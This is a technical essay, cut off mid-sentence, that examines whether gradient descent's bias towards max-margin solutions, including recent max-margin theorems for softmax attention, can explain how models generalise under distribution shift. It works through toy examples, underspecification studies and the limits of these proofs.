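# Whether margin maximisation by gradient descent and softmax attention can explain out-of-distribution generalisation

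## Margins, training bias and distribution shift

Out-of-distribution (OOD) generalisation is good performance by a machine-learning model on test data that come from a different distribution than its training data. Any such difference is called a distribution shift. For example, a skin-cancer classifier trained on one clinic's photographs may be used on photographs from another clinic's camera, and a model trained to add short numbers may be given long ones. The same network can lose almost no accuracy under one shift and fail badly under another, and no accepted theory predicts which will happen.

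One candidate theory of out-of-distribution generalisation comes from the mathematics of training. Gradient descent, the procedure used to train nearly all modern models, changes a model's weights (its adjustable numbers) in small steps, each in the direction that most reduces the loss, a measure of how badly the model does on its training examples. On some classification problems, it provably fits the examples and also moves towards the solution with the largest margin, which is the one that keeps the classes as far apart as possible. Similar theorems exist for softmax attention, the part of a transformer (the architecture of today's language models) that sets how much each piece of the input counts. Some researchers use this tendency to explain why models succeed under distribution shift, some use it to explain why they fail, and others think the explanation is something else.

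### What the training data leave open

A training set specifies what a model should do on the inputs it contains. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, begins its account of generalisation with the observation that infinitely many functions agree on those inputs but differ on others. Something besides the data must therefore determine which of these functions training produces.

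In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT, an early language model, 100 times to judge whether one sentence implies another. The runs differed only in the initial weights of the final classification layer and the order of the training examples. On new sentences of the same kind as the training set, all 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. On sentences built to defeat word-matching, where "the doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

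The effect also occurs in models other than BERT, which is long out of date. In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to accept or reject strings of brackets. Two rules fit the training data equally well, because every string either had equal numbers of opening and closing brackets and nested them properly, or did neither. All the models reached at least 99% accuracy on held-out strings of this kind. On strings like `)(`, where the counts match but the nesting is wrong, one cluster of models followed the count, another followed the nesting, and a small third cluster followed only the first symbol.

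D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) named the problem of underspecification in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*. A training pipeline is underspecified when it can return many predictors that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. They found this in computer vision, medical imaging, language processing and health records. Identically trained models often show different defects in deployment. Misleading patterns in the training data, the usual worry about shift, can't fully explain these differences, because any good learner would pick up the same patterns.

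The implicit bias of a training procedure is its tendency to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. Nobody can write this tendency down for most procedures, but for linear classification with gradient descent it can be described in terms of margins.

### The max-margin problem

A linear classifier multiplies each feature of an input $x$ by a weight, adds up the results to get a score $w \cdot x$, and predicts the label $+1$ if the score is positive and $-1$ if it is negative. Inputs with a score of zero form the decision boundary. If example $i$ has label $y_i$, the classifier classifies it correctly when $y_i\, w \cdot x_i > 0$. Data are separable when some choice of the model's weights classifies every example correctly.

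The margin of example $i$, $y_i\, w \cdot x_i$, is how far the score for the correct answer exceeds the threshold. With more than two classes, it is the score of the correct class minus the highest score among the wrong ones. Doubling $w$ doubles every margin without changing any prediction, so margins mean little unless we divide them by a norm, which measures the size of the weights. The $\ell_2$ norm $\|w\|$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights, and dividing by it turns the margin into the straight-line distance from the example to the boundary. The Frobenius norm is the same calculation applied to the entries of a matrix. The nuclear norm is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which the matrix stretches space along its principal directions, and the spectral norm is the largest of them. Which solution has the largest margin can depend on the norm. The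 norm used below is $\ell_2$.

A classifier's margin on a whole dataset is the margin of its worst example. To make this as large as possible relative to the norm, one can fix the margin at 1 and look for the smallest weights that achieve it:

$$\min_w \|w\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad y_i\, w \cdot x_i \ge 1 \ \text{for every } i.$$

The solution, $w_{mm}$, is the max-margin solution used in support vector machines. Its boundary lies at distance $1/\|w_{mm}\|$ from the nearest examples, which have a margin of exactly 1 and are called support vectors.

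A simple example of a max-margin solution uses four points from an illustration in *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data* (Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues, 2017). Two points, $(0.5, 1.5)$ and $(1.5, 0.5)$, have the label $+1$, and their mirror images through the origin have the label $-1$. The weights $(0, 1)$ use only the second coordinate and separate the data, with the nearest point 0.5 from the boundary. Giving every point a margin of at least 1 would require scaling them to $(0, 2)$, which has a norm of 2. The weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ give all four points a margin of 1 with a norm of about 0.71, so every point is about 1.41 from the boundary. These are the max-margin weights, and they use both coordinates equally.

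### Why gradient descent ends up there

Ordinary training contains no request for a large margin. The logistic loss, a standard loss for classification, charges an example with margin $m$ the amount $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, and that is all. Yet Soudry and colleagues proved that gradient descent on this loss, for any separable dataset, any starting point and any sufficiently small step size, yields after $t$ steps the weights

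$$w(t) = w_{mm} \log t + \rho(t).$$

For almost every dataset, the residual term $\rho(t)$ stays bounded. In degenerate cases it can grow, but no faster than $\log \log t$, so the first term still dominates. The weights therefore grow without bound while their direction converges to that of $w_{mm}$, which is called directional convergence.

The loss on every example is positive, however well $w$ classifies it, and scaling up a separating $w$ always reduces the loss. The gradient is never zero at a finite $w$, because a small move in the direction of any separating classifier lowers the loss on every example. But gradient descent with small steps on a smooth loss drives the gradient towards zero, so the norm of $w$ must grow without bound.

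The loss tends to zero along every separating direction, so growth of the weights alone does not determine their direction. The exponential tail of the logistic loss does. For a large margin $m$, the loss is almost exactly $e^{-m}$, and each example's contribution to the weight update is proportional to the same quantity. Suppose the weights grow along $w_{mm} \log t$. A support vector then has margin $\log t$ and contributes in proportion to $e^{-\log t} = 1/t$, while an example twice as far from the boundary has margin $2 \log t$ and contributes in proportion to $1/t^2$. Summed over all steps, the $1/t$ contributions grow without limit, as $\log t$, but the $1/t^2$ contributions have a finite sum. This finite sum and the starting point become negligible as the weights grow, so only the examples with the smallest margin affect the limiting direction. That direction must therefore be a combination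 of support vectors with non-negative coefficients. Together with the requirement that every margin be at least 1, this condition characterises the solution of the max-margin problem.

This result depends on the tail of the loss. Soudry and colleagues report follow-up work in which losses with polynomial or heavier tails do not lead to the max-margin solution. Convergence is also slow, because a term that grows as $\log t$ takes a very long time to dominate.

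Because the weights keep growing during training, the model becomes ever more confident in its error on any test example that the max-margin classifier gets wrong, and the test loss rises as $\log t$ even while the number of errors falls. Soudry and colleagues saw this in an image classifier whose validation error fell from 12.4% to 8.9% between epochs 50 and 4,000 while its validation loss rose from 0.52 to 1.18. They derive the effect for a validation set, but the derivation doesn't depend on where the misclassified example came from, so it also holds for shifted data. A rising loss on shifted data is therefore poor evidence that accuracy there is getting worse.

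### From linear classifiers to networks

Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, extended part of the result to deep networks. A network is homogeneous if multiplying all its weights by $c$ multiplies its output by $c^L$ for some fixed $L$. Networks of ReLU units (which pass positive inputs through and output zero otherwise) are homogeneous if they have no bias terms. The normalised margin of such a network is its smallest margin divided by $\|\theta\|^L$, where $\theta$ is the vector of all the weights. Lyu and Li proved that once a homogeneous network classifies every training example correctly with a small enough loss, a smoothed version of the normalised margin never decreases. They also proved that any direction the weights converge to is the direction of a Karush-Kuhn-Tucker (KKT) point of the max-margin problem. For ReLU networks,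 their proof covers gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

A KKT point meets the first-order conditions for an optimum. For linear classifiers the problem is convex, so only the best solution can meet them. *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks* (Vardi, Shamir and Srebro, 2021) shows that fully connected networks without nonlinear units also reach the global optimum, at any depth. With a single hidden layer of ReLU units, however, the KKT point may not be even a local optimum. The paper constructs a dataset on which gradient flow from random starting weights ends at such a point with positive probability. Gradient descent is therefore proven to maximise the margin only for linear classifiers and a few related models. For most networks, the margin rises and training ends at a stationary point, which may not maximise the margin.

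*Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extended the KKT result to networks that are only approximately homogeneous, including those with residual connections, which add a layer's input back to its output. Its conditions exclude normalisation layers and the softmax function (which turns attention's scores into weights that add up to 1), because the outputs of both stay bounded however large their inputs become. The result therefore doesn't cover networks with softmax attention, including ordinary transformers, so attention needs separate theorems. Optimisers other than gradient descent also need separate theorems, and *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) defines the margin relative to a chosen norm for this purpose.

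### Four kinds of shift

"Distribution shift" covers changes that have little in common, and a large margin bears on them in different ways.

In one kind of distribution shift, a correlation breaks or reverses. A spurious feature predicts the label in training but not reliably elsewhere, while an invariant feature keeps its relation to the label in every distribution under consideration. D'Amour and colleagues describe a network for diagnosing skin lesions that relied heavily on surgical ink, because doctors had drawn around the lesions they thought were cancerous. The ink was informative in the training set but would be missing wherever the network was used to help make the diagnosis. Such shortcuts can be undetectable from training scores. *From Shortcut to Induction Head* (2025) analyses a transformer whose training sequences always have two length parameters equal, so a rule based on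 position gets 100% training accuracy but fails when the two lengths differ. In the paper's theorems, whether the transformer learns that rule or the intended one depends on how diverse the training sequences are.

Another kind of shift moves every input slightly, through noise, blur or an adversary's tampering. The classifier's answer cannot change unless an input moves at least as far as its distance to the boundary, so each of the four points above could move by up to 1.41 in any direction and keep its label. For networks, Lyu and Li give a weaker guarantee, that a training example's distance to the boundary is at least the normalised margin divided by a constant that limits how fast the output can change as the input moves. Both guarantees concern training examples, so a test example is protected only if it also lies far enough from the boundary.

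Test sequences can also be longer than any in training. *Do Transformers Have the Ability for Periodicity Generalization?* (2026) summarises earlier studies in which standard transformers fitted the training distribution but often failed on much longer inputs or on variations of the same rules. But *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) describes a transformer that trained on problems of at most four reasoning steps and generalised to test sets with problems of up to eleven. It was trained by reinforcement learning that rewarded correct final answers, an objective quite different from the logistic loss in the margin theorems.

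Finally, familiar pieces can appear in new combinations, as when a model has learned two lookup tables separately and must apply one after the other. McCoy and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment with 5,000 recurrent networks on this task. Most of the networks failed to compose the tables, but a small number succeeded.

Distance to the boundary is hard to define for longer sequences and new combinations, because a string of 200 symbols is not a small perturbation of a string of 20. If margins explain anything about these shifts, they must do so indirectly, by influencing which internal features or parts of the input the model relies on.

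### What classical margin bounds leave out

Learning theory has long connected margins to generalisation. In a typical bound for linear classifiers, $n$ training examples are drawn independently from a distribution $P$. With high probability, the error rate on further draws from $P$ is at most the share of training examples with a normalised margin below $\gamma$, plus a term of order $R/(\gamma\sqrt{n})$, where $R$ is the largest norm of an input. Larger training margins give a smaller bound, but the bound applies only to draws from $P$ and does not cover shifted data.

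The proof of that statement requires the training and test distributions to be the same distribution $P$, and the sample provides information only about $P$. D'Amour and colleagues make the equivalent point about held-out validation, which they treat as a guarantee only for future data from the training distribution. One can get a bound for another distribution $Q$ by adding the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$, the largest difference in the probability they give to any event. But this extra term does not depend on the margin, and it equals 1 if $Q$ consists of inputs that never occur under $P$, which makes the bound worthless.

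The four points show that the margin alone does not determine which classifier does better under distribution shift. Suppose the first coordinate is spurious and flips its sign at test time, so that the positive examples become $(-0.5, 1.5)$ and $(-1.5, 0.5)$. The max-margin weights $(0.5, 0.5)$ misclassify half the points, while $(0, 1)$, with about a third of the margin, classifies all of them correctly. If the second coordinate flips instead, the max-margin weights again misclassify half the points, but $(0, 1)$ misclassifies all of them. The ranking of the two classifiers reverses, although the training data and margins are the same in both cases.

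### What an explanation has to do

With such a wide choice of shifts, someone can use margins to explain almost any result after the fact. They can say the model succeeded because its margin was large, or failed because the feature that enlarged the margin was the wrong one. AISI complains that most current accounts of OOD failure in language models are post-hoc explanations of this type, and asks for "quantitative theories that could have predicted failure in advance". That request suggests three tests.

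1. The explanation predicts the direction of the effect before anyone runs the experiment.
2. It applies to models as people actually train them.
3. Changing the margin, with as much else as possible held fixed, changes the outcome.

Prediction is hard even in toy settings. Weight decay explicitly pushes towards a small norm by shrinking the weights at every training step. Li and colleagues found that, of the two bracket rules, it favoured counting in their one-layer and three-layer models and nesting in their two-layer models. Predicting behaviour from the assumption that training finds the solution with the smallest norm therefore requires working out which rule that solution implements in each architecture.

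The second test is hard to pass because the theorems assume separable data, a loss driven to zero, and usually plain gradient descent. Text is not separable in the required sense if the same context continues in two different ways in the training corpus. The variation among McCoy's 100 models is also hard to explain, because they differed only in starting weights and example order. In the linear theory, the limit does not depend on the starting weights, and Soudry and colleagues note a later proof that random sampling of the examples does not change it either. A margin-based explanation would have to rely on the many KKT points that a deep network could converge to, or on training that stopped far short of the limit.

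Li and colleagues give a good reason to require evidence from intervention as well as prediction. They found attention heads (the units that carry out attention) whose patterns on training-type strings tracked violations of nesting, and models with such heads usually followed the nesting rule on unseen strings. The heads therefore predicted how models would generalise, but disabling them showed that some types had been suppressing the nesting rule. A measured margin could likewise predict OOD accuracy while being merely a by-product of its real cause, and only an experiment that changes the margin can tell whether this is so.

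## What has been proved about softmax attention

The margin theorems for deep networks don't cover the softmax, so several groups have proved separate theorems for attention since 2023. As in the linear theorem, the weights grow without bound and their direction converges to a max-margin solution. But the margin is a different quantity, and the conditions are much narrower.

### Attention as a weighted average

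A transformer represents its input as a sequence of tokens, such as word pieces or image patches, with a vector for each. An attention layer outputs a weighted average of these vectors. Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, studied about the simplest model that still contains the softmax:

$$f(X) = \langle Xv,\ \mathrm{softmax}(XWp)\rangle.$$

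The rows of $X$ are the token vectors $x_1, \dots, x_T$, each with $d$ entries. The matrix $W$ and the query vector $p$ together give each token a number $a_t = x_t^\top W p$, its attention logit. The softmax turns the logits into positive weights that add up to 1:

$$s_t = \frac{e^{a_t}}{\sum_\tau e^{a_\tau}}.$$

The vector $v$, called the output head, then turns the averaged token into a single number, whose sign is the predicted label.

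Because the head is linear, applying it to the average gives the same result as averaging the numbers $v \cdot x_t$. Let $Y$ be the true label, $+1$ or $-1$, and let $\gamma_t = Y\, v \cdot x_t$ be the score of token $t$. Then

$$Y f(X) = \sum_t s_t \gamma_t.$$

The left side is the ordinary margin of the example. The right side is a weighted average of token scores, so it cannot exceed the highest score in the sequence. A loss that decreases with the margin is therefore lowest when all the weight falls on the highest-scoring token, called the optimal token. The scores depend only on the head, so if the head stays fixed, training can only change the logits so that the optimal token gets more of the weight.

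### Why the weights grow and where they point

The softmax never gives a token a weight of exactly zero. Relative to the optimal token, the weight of token $t$ is

$$\frac{s_t}{s_{\text{opt}}} = e^{-(a_{\text{opt}} - a_t)},$$

which is positive for any finite gap between the two logits. Some weight always remains on worse tokens, so widening the gaps always lowers the loss. Doubling $W$ doubles every gap. If some $W$ ranks the optimal token first, scaling it up brings the loss ever closer to its lowest possible value, but no finite $W$ reaches it.

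To find the best direction, write $W = RU$, where $U$ has Frobenius norm 1 and $R$ is the size of the weights. Let $m_t = (x_{\text{opt}} - x_t)^\top U p$ be the gap that $U$ creates per unit of size. When every $m_t$ is positive and $R$ is large, the average score falls short of its maximum by

$$\gamma_{\text{opt}} - Yf(X) \approx \sum_{t \ne \text{opt}} (\gamma_{\text{opt}} - \gamma_t)\, e^{-R m_t}.$$

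As $R$ grows, the term with the smallest gap shrinks most slowly and comes to make up nearly the whole sum. At a given large $R$, the direction with the lowest loss therefore nearly maximises the smallest gap. The score differences in front of the exponentials have little effect on this direction, because multiplying $e^{-Rm}$ by a constant $c$ is equivalent to changing $m$ by $(\log c)/R$, which vanishes as $R$ grows. The scores therefore affect the limiting direction only by determining which token is optimal.

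With $n$ training sequences, each with its own query $z_i$, the same reasoning leads to one problem for all of them. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) states it as

$$\min_W \|W\|_F \quad \text{subject to} \quad (x_{i,\text{opt}} - x_{i,t})^\top W z_i \ge 1 \ \text{ for every } i \text{ and every non-optimal token } t.$$

In self-attention, the query $z_i$ is itself one of the tokens of the sequence.

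This argument compares the best possible weights at each size. As the permitted size grows, these weights trace a curve called the regularisation path. The path is a common stand-in for gradient descent, whose weights also grow over time, and the two converge to the same direction for linear classifiers on separable data. This isn't guaranteed for attention, because the loss isn't convex in $W$ and gradient descent only follows the local slope.

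The exponential comes from the tail of the logistic loss in the linear theorem, but from the softmax in attention. *Max-Margin Token Selection* therefore allows any smooth decreasing loss, even $\ell(u) = -u$, which has no exponential tail. The choice of loss still affects early training. In a simulation in the same paper with two optimal tokens of different scores, $\ell(u) = -u$ pulled the weights towards the token with the higher score, and the logistic loss pulled them towards the one with the lower score.

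### Three tokens by hand

Consider a sequence with token A at $(0, 0)$, B at $(1, 0)$ and C at $(-0.1, 1)$, positions taken from an illustration in *Max-Margin Token Selection*. Suppose we fix $W$ to the identity and train only $p$, so that a token at $x$ has logit $p \cdot x$. The paper proves that training $W$ with a fixed query follows a matching path. Suppose also that A, B and C have scores 0, 0.5 and 1. We can choose these scores freely because the head can use a third coordinate that doesn't affect the logits.

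C is the optimal token, and the constraints for selecting it are

$$-0.1p_1 + p_2 \ge 1 \ \text{ (C over A)}, \qquad -1.1p_1 + p_2 \ge 1 \ \text{ (C over B)}.$$

The shortest vector that meets the first constraint is $(-0.1, 1)/1.01$, or about $(-0.099, 0.990)$. It gives C a lead of about 1.1 over B, so it also meets the second constraint and is the max-margin solution. Only A limits it, as a support vector limits a linear classifier. When $p$ equals this vector, C gets 59% of the attention. Multiplying $p$ by five raises this to 98.9%, and multiplying it by ten raises it to 99.99%.

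Gradient descent can also end up selecting B. The constraints for B are $p_1 \ge 1$ (B over A) and $1.1p_1 - p_2 \ge 1$ (B over C), and the shortest solution is $(1, 0)$. If $p$ has reached $(R, 0)$ with $R$ large, A's attention weight relative to B's is $e^{-R}$ and C's is $e^{-1.1R}$. A has a lower score than B, so gradient descent reduces A's weight, which moves $p$ further along $(1, 0)$. C has a higher score than B, so increasing C's weight would also lower the loss, but the gradient term from C shrinks relative to the term from A in proportion to $e^{-0.1R}$. A run that starts far enough along $(1, 0)$ therefore never turns towards C.

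In a run that starts at $p = 0$, by contrast, all three tokens begin with a weight of one third, and the first gradient step points exactly along $(-0.1, 1)$, the max-margin direction for C. Selecting either B or C gives this sequence the correct label, since both tokens have positive scores. Two models could therefore agree on the training data but depend on different tokens.

### What gradient descent reaches

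*Max-Margin Token Selection* defines a choice of one token per sequence as locally optimal if every selected token has a higher score than its neighbours. The neighbours are the tokens whose constraints hold with equality when the max-margin problem is solved with the selected tokens in place of the optimal ones. B is locally optimal because its only neighbour, A, has a lower score. C has a higher score than B, but it isn't a neighbour of B.

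The paper proves that gradient descent converges to a locally optimal direction if it starts with large enough weights inside a narrow cone around that direction. This holds for any dataset on which the max-margin problem for the selected tokens has a solution. The paper proves a converse only for the regularisation path. If all scores differ and the tokens are in general position, a path confined to a small cone can't converge to a direction that isn't locally optimal. Gradient descent could in principle still converge to one.

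Convergence to the globally optimal direction, which selects the highest-scoring token in every sequence, is much harder to prove. The regularisation path converges to it whenever each sequence has a single optimal token and the problem has a solution. For gradient descent, *Max-Margin Token Selection* proves convergence only for a single training sequence in which all non-optimal tokens have the same score. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves it for many sequences under two conditions. The first gradient step from zero must rank every optimal token first, and all later steps must keep a minimum margin relative to the size of the weights. The second condition depends on the path of training, so it cannot be checked from the data alone.

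The same paper shows that the problem has a solution for almost every dataset if $d \ge \max(T-1, n)$, where $d$ is the number of entries in each token vector, $T-1$ is the number of non-optimal tokens in each sequence, and $n$ is the number of training sequences. This follows from counting equations. For each sequence, some vector $u_i$ must satisfy $(x_{i,\text{opt}} - x_{i,t}) \cdot u_i = 1$ for all $T-1$ non-optimal tokens, and $d \ge T-1$ unknowns are enough for this. A single matrix $W$ must then satisfy $W z_i = u_i$ for all $n$ sequences. Such a matrix exists when the queries $z_i$ are linearly independent, which requires $d \ge n$.

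The paper's proof doesn't depend on which tokens are optimal, so it shows that under this condition attention can separate any choice of one token per sequence, sensible or not. Separability in wide models is therefore not evidence that attention has learned anything meaningful. Large language models don't meet the condition, because they train on far more sequences than their vectors have entries. The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so their data might still be separable, though this theorem doesn't prove that it is.

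Vasudeva, Deora and Thrampoulidis (2024), in *Implicit Bias and Fast Convergence Rates for Self-attention*, removed the restriction to one sequence and the condition on the path. They proved that, with a fixed head, training converges to the globally optimal direction from small starting weights in any direction. They also gave the first convergence rates, for normalised gradient descent, which divides each gradient by its length so that the steps don't shrink as the loss flattens. After $t$ steps, the distance between the normalised weights and the max-margin direction is at most of order $t^{-3/4}$. The norm of the weights grows in proportion to $t$, and the attention on non-optimal tokens falls exponentially. Ordinary gradient descent also converges under the same conditions.

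Those conditions require all non-optimal tokens in a sequence to have equal scores, and tokens to be nearly at right angles to one another across sequences, except for optimal tokens that share a label. In Vasudeva and colleagues' example, meeting these conditions requires vectors whose length grows roughly as $n^2T^2$. Ordinary text would violate the second condition if the same unimportant word occurred in two sequences, because it would have the same vector in both.

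### Separate key and query matrices

In practice $W$ is a product $KQ^\top$ of a key matrix and a query matrix, and training adjusts the two separately. This changes which norm training keeps small. For two numbers $k$ and $q$, $\tfrac12(k^2 + q^2)$ is at least $|kq|$, with equality when $|k| = |q|$. The same reasoning applies to each singular value of $W$, so the minimum of $\tfrac12(\|K\|_F^2 + \|Q\|_F^2)$ for a given $W$ is the nuclear norm of $W$.

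The two norms can rank the same matrices differently. A matrix with singular values 1 and 1 has a Frobenius norm of 1.41 and a nuclear norm of 2. For a matrix with singular values 1.7 and 0, both norms are 1.7. The first matrix has the smaller Frobenius norm and the second has the smaller nuclear norm, so training $K$ and $Q$ separately should favour matrices with few non-zero singular values.

*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* proves that, along the regularisation path, $W$ converges to the solution with the smallest Frobenius norm when it is trained directly, and to one with the smallest nuclear norm when its two factors are trained separately. The paper's convergence theorems for gradient descent cover only direct training, and it lists gradient descent on the two factors as an open problem.

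In *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024) solved part of that problem for gradient flow. Their first theorem covers diagonal key and query matrices trained on the exponential loss with a fixed head. It assumes that all non-optimal tokens have equal scores, that the initial loss is small, and that the direction of the weights converges. Under these assumptions, the limit minimises the nuclear norm among diagonal solutions.

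A second theorem by Sheen and colleagues allows more general matrices but requires special data. Optimal tokens of different sequences must be orthogonal, each query must be parallel to its sequence's optimal token, and the other tokens must come in balanced pairs. The initial matrices must be aligned with this structure. Both theorems also require key and query vectors at least as long as the token vectors, while attention heads in practice commonly use shorter ones. The nuclear-norm result is plausible for real attention layers, and Sheen and colleagues point to evidence that pre-trained transformer weights tend to have low rank. However, nobody has derived the result for attention layers as they are set up in practice.

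### Next-token prediction

The results so far concern sequences with a single label, whereas language models learn to predict the next token. *Mechanics of Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2024) extended the theory to that task. The extension includes the case where the same context has different continuations, which the linear theorem can't handle.

The analysis summarises the training data as a set of directed graphs, one for each possible last token of a context. Whenever token $y$ follows a context, the graph for that context's last token gets an arrow from $y$ to every token in the context. Two tokens have equal priority if arrows lead from each to the other. If arrows lead only one way, the token they start from has strict priority over the other. The max-margin problem requires tokens of equal priority to have equal logits, and a token with strict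 priority over another to have a logit at least 1 higher.

Suppose that two training contexts contain the tokens a, b and c and end in c, and that the next token is a after one and b after the other. The graph has arrows from a to b and from b to a, so these two have equal priority, and both have strict priority over c. As training proceeds, the weights come to resemble

$$W \approx C \cdot W_{\text{svm}} + W_{\text{fin}},$$

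where $W_{\text{svm}}$ is the max-margin solution and $C$ grows without bound. The first term drives the attention on c towards zero. The second stays finite and divides the attention between a and b, evenly in this case because each was correct once.

Gradient descent reaches this limit from any starting point, because the loss is convex in $W$ under the paper's assumptions. These assumptions are that the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct token, that the next token already occurs in the context, and that the output head matches the token vectors exactly, giving 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other. The last assumption can hold only if the vocabulary is no larger than $d$, and language models usually have vocabularies many times larger. *Dynamics of Spontaneous Topic Changes in Next Token Prediction with Self-Attention* (2025) builds on the same graphs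 and convergence theorem, and also uses the logarithmic loss.

This result comes closer than the others to describing behaviour on new inputs, because the priorities also apply to contexts that never occurred in training. After the two examples above, the learned ranking implies that the model would predict b for a context that contains only b and c and ends in c, but the theorem gives no reason to expect that prediction to be right. The graph contains no ranking for a token that never appeared in a training context with the same last token.

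### How closely simulations match

Simulations on small random problems mostly agree with the theory. Li, Huang and colleagues trained attention on 100 random datasets, each with six sequences of four tokens, and measured the correlation between the trained weights and $W_{\text{svm}}$, where 1 means the same direction. After 4,000 steps, the correlation averaged about 0.987, and it averaged more than 0.99 on datasets with no ties in priority. With a squared loss, or with a more general output head, the weights usually matched a locally optimal solution better than the global one.

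*Transformers as Support Vector Machines* reports experiments on 500 random problems for each of several vector lengths $d$. Each problem had five sequences of five tokens. The share of runs that converged to the globally optimal solution approached 100% as $d$ grew. At smaller $d$, many runs converged to locally optimal solutions, and some reached neither a global nor a local one. The one-sided local theorem allows such runs, but the theory doesn't predict where they end up. When the global solution had a small margin or didn't exist, gradient descent tended to converge to a local one with a larger margin.

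The same paper also reports an average correlation above 0.99 for a harder case, in which a nonlinear head makes it useful to combine several tokens. This average comes from the larger values of $d$ tested, on problems with only three sequences of four tokens. It excludes every run in which any attention weight fell between $10^{-6}$ and $10^{-3}$, to get a clean split between selected and suppressed tokens. The comparison took the selected tokens and their mixing proportions from the trained model, and used whichever combination of the finite and max-margin parts best matched the trained weights. The result shows that a max-margin formula describes the final weights well once one knows which tokens were selected, but not that anyone could have predicted the selection, which is what matters for behaviour on new data.

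Evidence from a full-sized architecture is much less specific. *Max-Margin Token Selection* reports an experiment with a vision transformer trained from scratch for 400 epochs on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images. Its attention concentrated on fewer image patches as the norm of the last layer's attention weights grew. This fits the theory, but scaling up the weights in almost any direction concentrates softmax attention, and the experiment didn't compare the weights' direction with a max-margin solution.

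### Token margins and class margins

The constraint $(x_{\text{opt}} - x_t)^\top W z \ge 1$ compares two tokens in the same sequence. The label affects the constraint only by determining which token is optimal. Sheen et al. and Vasudeva et al. both stress that this differs from the classical problem, which separates examples of one class from examples of another.

A large token margin doesn't even guarantee that the training examples are classified correctly. If we subtract 2 from each score in the three-token example, A, B and C have scores of $-2$, $-1.5$ and $-1$. C is still the optimal token and the max-margin problem is unchanged. As the weights grow in the direction of the max-margin solution, the lead of C's logit tends to infinity, but the example's class margin tends to $-1$, so it is misclassified. A trained head would normally correct this, but most of the theorems hold the head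 fixed.

Arguments that depend on the class margin therefore don't apply to the token margin. The classical bound on test error uses the margin of the predicted label, and it would be false if the token margin were used instead. A class margin also gives a minimum distance that an input must move before its label changes, while a token margin only gives the distance that the tokens must move before a different one has the highest logit. That change may not affect the label. In the original example, the answer would stay the same if attention shifted from C to B.

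The softmax makes the difference. *Transformers are almost optimal metalearners for linear classification* (2025) analyses a transformer without softmax. Its output is a linear function of the trained matrix, so the linear theorem applies directly, and the weights converge in direction to the solution with the largest class margin.

When attention and the output head are trained together, both margins can play a part.

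In *Max-Margin Token Selection*, the optimal tokens are then those that give the largest class margin when attention selects them. Under further conditions, the head converges to the max-margin classifier of the selected tokens, and the attention weights converge to a max-margin token separation. If a selected token isn't a support vector of the head's problem, attention only has to rank it first, without any particular margin. These results are again about the regularisation path.

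Vasudeva and colleagues analysed gradient-based training of the attention weights and the head on random data with two tokens per sequence, where the optimal token has the larger norm. The attention weights approach the max-margin direction, but the error shrinks only as $1/\log t$. For the head, the theorem guarantees about a quarter of the maximum class margin in the limit. In their introduction, they claim convergence to the max-margin classifier, but this theorem does not establish that. The required vector length grows as the fourth power of the number of sequences, so doubling the number of sequences requires vectors at least sixteen times as long.

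Later work shows that attention need not maximise its own margin when it is trained jointly with a linear layer. *How Transformers Learn Regular Language Recognition* (2025) studies the two layers as they learn to recognise simple formal languages. Attention first learns a pattern that makes the two classes separable. It then barely changes, while the linear layer grows logarithmically and converges to the max-margin classifier of attention's outputs. The result depends on a scaling factor that slows the attention updates, so other training set-ups may behave differently.

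*Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions* (2026) finds a more general tendency. When gradient flow trains the attention scores together with the values being averaged, attention concentrates on a few tokens, even when more evenly spread attention could represent the same predictor. This supports the idea that training favours selection, but concentration is a weaker property than separating the selected tokens from the rest with the largest margin. *Attention with Trained Embeddings Provably Selects Important Tokens* (2025) extends the analysis to training the token vectors along with the query. Its proof that the selected tokens are useful relies on a specific model of the data.

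### More layers and new data

Most of these theorems cover a single attention layer. *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* suggests viewing a deep transformer as a hierarchy of max-margin token selectors, but does not prove it, and lists the extension to multiple layers and multiple heads among its open problems.

*Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studies a minimal model of an induction mechanism, a two-stage circuit in which one attention head records what preceded each token and another uses this record to find an earlier match and copy what followed it. Under some technical assumptions, gradient descent on the squared loss drives the second stage's weights towards a max-margin solution, and their norm grows as the logarithm of training time. This is surprising because a squared loss may have minima at finite weights. The theorem covers only this simplified circuit and doesn't extend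 to a transformer that must learn the circuit from among many alternatives.

None of the max-margin theorems guarantees anything about test data from another distribution. Their constraints cover only the tokens in the training sequences, and *Transformers as Support Vector Machines* lists generalisation as a direction for future work. In the three-token example, suppose a test sequence contains A, B and C plus a new token D at $(0, 2)$. The max-margin $p$ gives C a logit of 1 and D a logit of 1.98. When $p$ is ten times as large, D gets more than 99.9% of the attention, whatever its score. The model therefore does well on the new sequence if D has a high score, but makes a confident mistake if D's score is negative.

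## The view that margin maximisation explains success on new distributions

The max-margin theorems describe the solution that training converges to. Explaining good performance on shifted data also requires an argument about the shift. Such arguments exist for small changes to an input, facts that follow from other facts, copying from the context, and classification from examples in a prompt. The margin has a different role in each. The most striking result, on inferred facts, depends at least as much on the choice of norm as on the margin.

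### Small displacements

Suppose a linear classifier gives every training example a margin of at least 1. Suppose also that a test input $x_i + \delta$ has the same label as the training input $x_i$ and lies less than $1/\|w\|$ away from it. Then

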